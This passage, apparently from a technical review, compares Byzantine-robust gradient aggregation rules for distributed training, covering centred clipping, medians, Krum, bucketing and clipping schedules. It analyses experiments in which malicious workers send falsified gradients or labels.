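The bucketing paper's theorems assume that the same workers are attackers throughout training. The noise-free example does not need this assumption. As long as at most five workers attack in each round, the trimmed mean's output is between 0.5x and 1.5x, so x still moves towards 0.

Worker momentum makes attacks more dangerous when the attacking workers change over time, because a worker's running average still contains its old false gradients after it becomes honest again. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack on three workers, only one of which sends false gradients in any round. If the newest gradient has weight α in the average, the attacker changes every 1/(3α) rounds. With α = 0.1, the attacker changes about every three rounds, while each average reflects roughly the last ten. All three averages therefore stay contaminated, and no robust rule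 can recover the right answer from them. In their simulation, training converged to the wrong point.

An agnostic rule can adapt only to the vectors it receives. If they all contain the same false component, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Could the server shrink the radius on a schedule?

In the first example, a preset radius stops training because it stays at 10. If the server reduced the radius by 10% every round, attackers who always sent the largest negative value within it could not stop training. The parameter would settle at about a third of the current radius and reach 0.02 after 50 rounds.

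But the schedule has to suit the problem. If the server halved the radius every round, it would soon clip the honest gradients so much that the parameter would stop at about 1.8. Under the same attack, the slower schedule can move the parameter by at most 30 in total, so a run that started too far away, at x = 50, would end at least 20 from the optimum.

A clipping schedule can match the adaptive guarantee if we know enough about the problem. Suppose we know that x starts within 5 of the optimum, that the mean honest gradient is x, that no honest gradient is longer than 1.5 times the distance to the optimum, and that a fifth of the workers are attackers. A starting radius of 7.5 leaves every honest gradient unclipped and lets the attackers shift the output by at most 1.5. The next distance is then at most 0.6 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, so we can reduce the radius by a quarter and repeat the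 argument. This is the same rate that κ = 1 guarantees, but the adaptive rule needs only the number of attackers.

Chen, Kar and Moura (2017), in *Resilient Distributed Estimation*, proved that a schedule of this kind can reach the exact answer. In their problem, a network of agents estimates a fixed quantity while attackers falsify some of the agents' measurements. Honest measurements are exact, so they agree perfectly. Each agent clips the difference between its measurement and its current estimate to a radius that all agents can compute in advance.

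The radius is an upper bound on the remaining error. Apart from terms for disagreement between neighbours, each round multiplies it by 1 − α(1 − 2s), where α is the weight of the new measurement and s is an upper bound on the attackers' share. To compute the schedule, the agents need s, a bound on the size of the unknown quantity, the number of agents and two constants that describe the network. The method tolerates different false measurements in each round, as long as fewer than half are false. But because α declines over time, the proven error bound falls more slowly than 1/t after t rounds, whereas an agnostic rule can converge linearly in the noise-free setting above.

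*Resilient Distributed Parameter Estimation with Heterogeneous Data* (2018) extends the method to noisy measurements. If the noise is unbounded, no sequence of radii can guarantee that honest measurements stay unclipped, so the paper uses a different schedule that lets some of them be clipped.

The radius is meant to cover the disagreement among honest machines, but a larger radius can also let attackers push those machines' models further apart, which then calls for a still larger radius. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) analyses this circular problem in a network without a server and finds a sufficient radius only when the attackers' total influence is below an explicit limit.

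To schedule the clipping radius for a neural network, the server would have to predict how quickly the honest gradients will shrink. This is difficult because the loss is not convex and the gradients may grow again during training. If they do, a schedule that has already reduced the radius would clip them heavily, while a radius computed from the current vectors would grow with them.

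## What do training experiments show?

In experiments from 2021 and 2022, centred clipping often beat medians and Krum, even though its preset radius makes it non-agnostic. Most of its lead came from tests in which the other rules discarded honest workers' gradients, and the simulated attackers did little to exploit the radius. In a 2025 comparison, centred clipping collapsed when 40% of workers attacked. None of these experiments recorded how the aggregation error changed as honest workers agreed more, so they don't directly test the main advantage of an agnostic rule.

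### Early tests on shared data

For *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. The 25 workers all drew on the same data and made 100 passes through it. Centred clipping had the best accuracy in almost every test. Worker momentum generally helped all the rules. Without it, attackers who hid small shifts in the noise caused a large drop in accuracy under every rule.

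The test of clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 mentioned earlier used the same set-up without momentum, with one, three or five passes per round. Final accuracy was stable across all nine combinations. The largest radius probably clipped nothing. A radius of 0.1 probably shortened most gradients, but each round started from the previous output, so small corrections could add up over many rounds.

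### Accuracy lost without any attackers

Some rules do badly even when every worker is honest. *Learning from History* also tested 16 honest workers on handwritten digits from MNIST. About half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. Each worker drew one image at a time. Krum and both medians stopped at 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not stop there. However, the amount the trimmed mean drops was set by the attackers' share, which was zero here, so it presumably dropped nothing and returned the plain average.

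Larger batches would have solved the problem in that test, because each would have contained several digits. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues ruled out this solution by sorting the images by digit before dividing them among the workers. A worker that holds only one digit sends a gradient for that digit, however large its batch is.

They also tested the copying attack on sorted data, this time with all digits equally common. Five of the 25 workers were attackers. The attackers tracked the honest workers' gradients for about one pass through the data, found the direction in which those gradients varied most, and then copied an honest worker whose gradient lay far along it.

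The table shows accuracy in both tests, with each rule alone and after bucketing in groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers: alone | In pairs | Copying attack: alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
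| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

When all workers drew on the same data, every rule scored at least 97.7% without attackers and at least 90% under the copying attack. The large drops in score therefore come from differences between workers' data.

The test images were as unevenly distributed as the training images, so a model that recognised only the seven most common digits could score 99.3%. The scores near 99% therefore show that centred clipping does as well as the plain average, but they don't show that a model trained with either method learned the rarest digits.

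### Why the rule with a preset radius did so well

Without attackers, the medians' losses can only come from discarding honest gradients, and these losses account for the whole 16-point gap between centred clipping and the geometric median in that test. Grouping workers in pairs removed nearly 15 of those points. The second column is a fairer comparison because the geometric median alone does not meet the full definition of an agnostic rule.

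With pairs, the gap was only about 1.4 points in both tests. Part of this gap came from the choice of group size. With no attackers, the group size given by the theory is a single group of all workers, which would have matched the plain average's 98.75%.

Krum's selections showed the same problem in a separate test with 20 workers, some of which falsified their labels. Krum selected an attacker's gradient in almost every round. Each honest worker held only one or two kinds of digit, while the attackers could use the whole dataset. The attackers' gradients therefore probably lay close together near the middle, and Krum is designed to select a typical vector. Bucketing spread the selections more evenly among the workers.

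The attacks were also weak against a rule that averages most of its inputs. If every vector lies within the clipping radius, centred clipping returns their plain average. The next table shows what this average would be in the bucketing paper's tests with five attackers among 25 workers, where g is the honest workers' mean.

| Attack | What each attacker sends | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | about −g | 0.6g |
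| Inner-product manipulation | −0.1g | 0.78g |
| Small shifts hidden in the noise | g shifted by 0.25 standard deviations | g shifted by 0.05 standard deviations |
| Copying one worker | that worker's gradient | one fifth of the way from g to that gradient |

With plain averaging, bit flipping and inner-product manipulation shorten the server's step without reversing it, and the other two attacks shift it only a little. A median can reverse the step. In *Learning from History*, 11 of the 25 workers sent −0.1g. If the noise in each parameter is much larger than g, about seven of the 14 honest values lie on each side of the attackers' identical values, so the median is one of the attackers' values and points the wrong way. The plain average is 0.52g, which only slows training.

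An attack designed for centred clipping would send vectors exactly as long as the radius allows, all in the same harmful direction. In the closest test to this, four of the ten workers were attackers and sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million. Karimireddy and colleagues report that centred clipping with a radius of 100 withstood the attack. Clipping was clearly necessary here, but random vectors do not keep pushing in one direction, so the attack was weaker than the radius allowed.

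In the copying test, centred clipping scored 1.2 points less than the plain average, so it must have shortened some vectors. That test lasted only 600 rounds, compared with 4,500 for the test without attackers. Even the plain average reached only 93% when workers drew on the same data, which is low for MNIST. A preset radius should do the most harm once the honest gradients are short compared with it, and they probably had not become that short in this test.

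Accuracy can also fail to reflect such harm, because it counts an image as correct if the right digit gets the highest score, whether the model gives that digit a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. An attacker could therefore keep the parameters some distance from the optimum without changing many of the model's answers. The training loss would be more likely to reveal this.

### Scaling the radius with momentum

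The bucketing paper's rule of thumb, a radius of 10/(1 − β), also did well under every attack without being tuned for each one. Karimireddy and colleagues compared it with other scalings in runs of 1,200 rounds with five attackers among 25 workers, and found that bucketing made it more stable.

The researchers say it failed under falsified labels at a momentum coefficient β of 0.99, where the radius is 1,000, because gradients were very long and workers' data differed.

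The step size may also have contributed. PyTorch's version of momentum lengthens both the workers' vectors and the server's steps. If the paper's default learning rate of 0.01 applied here, the effective rate rose from 0.1 at β = 0.9 to 1.0 at β = 0.99. A fair test of the radius would reduce the learning rate as β increases, so that only the radius and the amount of averaging change.

### Where centred clipping collapses

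Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) ran a harder comparison in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them attackers. Their method, FedLAW, gives each worker a weight and adjusts the weights during training to lower the loss.

The workers formed ten groups, one for each class of image. The moderately uneven split gave each group 60% of its class's images, and the very uneven split gave it 90%. The attackers filled whole groups, so when they made up 40% of the workers, they controlled the groups for four of the ten classes.

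The table shows accuracy on moderately uneven data when attackers reversed their gradients. Random guessing gives 10%.

| Rule | 10% attackers | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW | 74.5% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Centred clipping | 71.4% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 70.8% | 65.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.9% | 68.1% | 60.5% | 42.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.1% | 67.2% | 59.2% | 42.4% |
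| Plain average | 67.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Centred clipping was much more accurate than the coordinate-wise median with 30% attackers, but its accuracy fell to chance with 40%. The same happened with 40% attackers on very uneven data, and grouping workers in pairs did not help in either case. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean lost accuracy more gradually.

This pattern is consistent with a limited radius of protection, but the test doesn't show that every preset radius would fail, because Parsa and colleagues used a validation set to choose between only two, 0.1 and 10. A value between them might have worked. Their results also vary between tasks. When attackers combined reversed gradients with random parameters, centred clipping diverged on MNIST but reached 46.0% on very uneven CIFAR-10 data with 40% attackers.

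The geometric median collapsed even earlier, although it has no radius, probably because the server only approximated it. The usual algorithm repeatedly computes a weighted average in which vectors farther from the current estimate count less, and Parsa and colleagues stopped it after three steps. If 60 honest workers send 0, 40 attackers send D, and the algorithm starts from the plain average, 0.4D, its next three estimates are 0.31D, 0.23D and 0.16D. The exact median is 0, so the error after three steps is 0.16D, which the attackers can make as large as they like by increasing D. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, the error after three steps is only 0.004D.

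The uneven data would also limit the accuracy of a perfect rule in this comparison. With 40% attackers, honest workers hold only 27% of the images from the four affected classes in the moderately uneven split, and 7% in the very uneven one. The honest mean therefore gives these classes little weight. FedLAW's accuracy fell from 70.3% in the first split to 59.4% in the second, and part of that loss may come from missing data rather than the attack.

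### When the plain average beats robust rules

Reversed gradients ruin the plain average, but falsified labels may do it little harm. In one of Parsa and colleagues' attacks, attackers put a black square on their images and labelled them at random. On very uneven data with 40% attackers, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Geometric median in pairs | 59.7% |
| Geometric median | 59.0% |
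| Centred clipping | 56.5% |
| Plain average | 55.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 52.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 52.1% |
| Krum | 10.1% |

The plain average beat the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. Random labels produce conflicting gradients that partly cancel when averaged. A rule that drops unusual gradients may lose information from honest workers without removing much harm.

When attackers replaced each label systematically, robust rules had a smaller advantage on very uneven data. With 20% attackers, the geometric median in pairs beat the plain average 71.5% to 67.6% on moderately uneven data, but only 57.1% to 54.9% on very uneven data. With 40% attackers and very uneven data, the plain average was slightly ahead, at 41.2% to 40.2%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful given how much the runs varied.

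A short calculation shows when averaging can have the better guarantee. Suppose the mean of the false gradients lies at most A from the honest mean. The plain average moves only a fraction δ of the way towards the false gradients, so its squared error is at most

δ²A²

The smallest error that any robust rule can guarantee against arbitrary attacks is δ/(1 − 2δ) times V, the honest gradients' average squared distance to their mean. The plain average's bound is lower whenever

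A² < V / (δ(1 − 2δ))

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = 1/4, where it equals 8V. The average therefore has the better guarantee for any share of attackers below one half if the mean of the false gradients lies within about 2.8√V of the honest mean. A real gradient computed on falsified labels often cannot be very far from the honest mean, and V is large when honest workers have very different data.

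Small shifts hidden in the noise can also meet this condition. If attackers shift every parameter by z standard deviations, A² is z²V, so any z below 2.8 meets it. The standard formula for this attack gives a z of about 0.9 when 80 of 200 workers are attackers, as in Parsa and colleagues' experiment. On very uneven data, the plain average reached 33.0% accuracy there, compared with 28.3% for FedLAW, and five other robust rules ended within two points of random guessing.

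Averaging is a reasonable defence only if something prevents attackers from sending arbitrary vectors, because otherwise A has no limit. A robust rule has lower accuracy in some of these tests because it also protects against attacks that falsified labels cannot produce.

### Tests of the self-adjusting rule

Gaucher and colleagues tested their self-adjusting clipping rule against attackers who searched for the most harmful attack strength in each setting. This tests the rule better than a fixed attack would, because the attackers can respond to how the rule sets its clipping radius. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 40 honest workers and up to 20 attackers, who hid their shifts within the differences between honest gradients.

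The experiments measured training loss instead of accuracy. The table shows how much of the initial excess loss remained when progress stopped. "Failed" means the loss ended above its starting value.

| How digits were split among workers | 1 attacker | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone | 0.35% | 7.7% | 29% | failed |
| Mildly uneven | 1.6% | 24% | 88% | failed |
| Uneven | 4.6% | 87% | failed | failed |
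| Very uneven | 47% | failed | failed | failed |

The failures in the last column are expected, since 20 attackers are a third of the 60 workers and the rule's guarantee requires fewer than a third. Uneven data can make the rule fail with far fewer attackers. Five were enough to make training fail on very uneven data, while ten left 29% of the excess loss when workers had the same mix of digits.

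With one attacker, the remaining loss was about 130 times lower when workers had the same mix of data than when their data was very uneven. We would expect this if the aggregation error shrinks with the spread of the honest gradients. But the comparison is between different datasets, not early and late rounds of the same run. The table also includes no rule with a preset radius, so we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the radius.

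The training method made little difference to where progress stopped. On mildly uneven data with one attacker, ordinary gradient descent and three faster methods all ended at 1.6%, though they took between 10 and 339 rounds to get there. This suggests the remaining loss came from aggregation error rather than slow optimisation.

Gaucher and colleagues also compared their rule with the trimmed mean, Krum and CAF, the filter that looks for directions of unusually high variance, with one attacker among 41 workers. CAF reached a lower final loss, as its stronger theoretical guarantee would suggest, but its progress was very unstable. They report these results as graphs without exact figures, so the size of CAF's advantage is hard to judge.

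The classifier was too simple to fit every worker's data perfectly, and the training objective penalised large parameters. Honest gradients therefore still differed at the optimum, which made some error unavoidable. The experiment tests how the rule performs when disagreement persists, but it cannot show whether training converges exactly when disagreement disappears. Adaptive robust clipping, the other rule that sets its limit by ranking, raised accuracy considerably on harder image tasks, but those results do not separate the aggregation error from other effects on training.

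### The measurement that is missing

The central claim for agnostic rules is that their aggregation error falls with the spread of honest workers' gradients during training. None of the four papers measures both quantities late in a run. Karimireddy and colleagues measured B², the ratio of the spread to the squared gradient, for networks of different widths, which does not measure the rule's error.

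Some experiments measured aggregation error on artificial vectors. Every entry of an honest vector was +1 or −1 at random, and the attackers all copied one honest worker. Krum and both medians had larger errors than the plain average in all the settings tested. With five attackers among 25 workers, the plain average is off by about 0.2 in each entry, while the coordinate-wise median returns +1 or −1 and is typically off by more than 0.8. These results show that a robust rule can be less accurate than averaging against a mild attack, but they don't show how its error changes as honest workers learn.

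The missing measurement would be easy to make in a simulation, because researchers know which workers are honest. In each round they could record the honest spread and the error, meaning the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. The attackers would have to keep searching for harmful vectors during training, as Gaucher and colleagues' attackers do. If the spread fell towards zero, the ratio of error to spread should rise without limit for centred clipping with a preset radius but stay bounded for an agnostic rule. Researchers could also test whether training reaches the exact optimum by using a model that can fit all the honest data.

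The four papers also don't show what happens in large models, since the networks they tested were small image classifiers. Covenant-72B is a much larger model trained by a changing group of outside participants, but nobody can compute the honest mean in an open run because nobody knows for certain who is honest.

Medians may also perform better in image tests than they would in language-model training. *Learning from History* cites evidence that gradient noise is close to a bell curve for standard image tasks with large batches, but that very large gradients, though rare, are more common in language tasks. It gives the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x of at least 1. The mean is 1.5 but the median is only 1.26, because rare large values raise the mean more than the median. Adding workers would not close this gap, since the median of their values would converge to 1.26.
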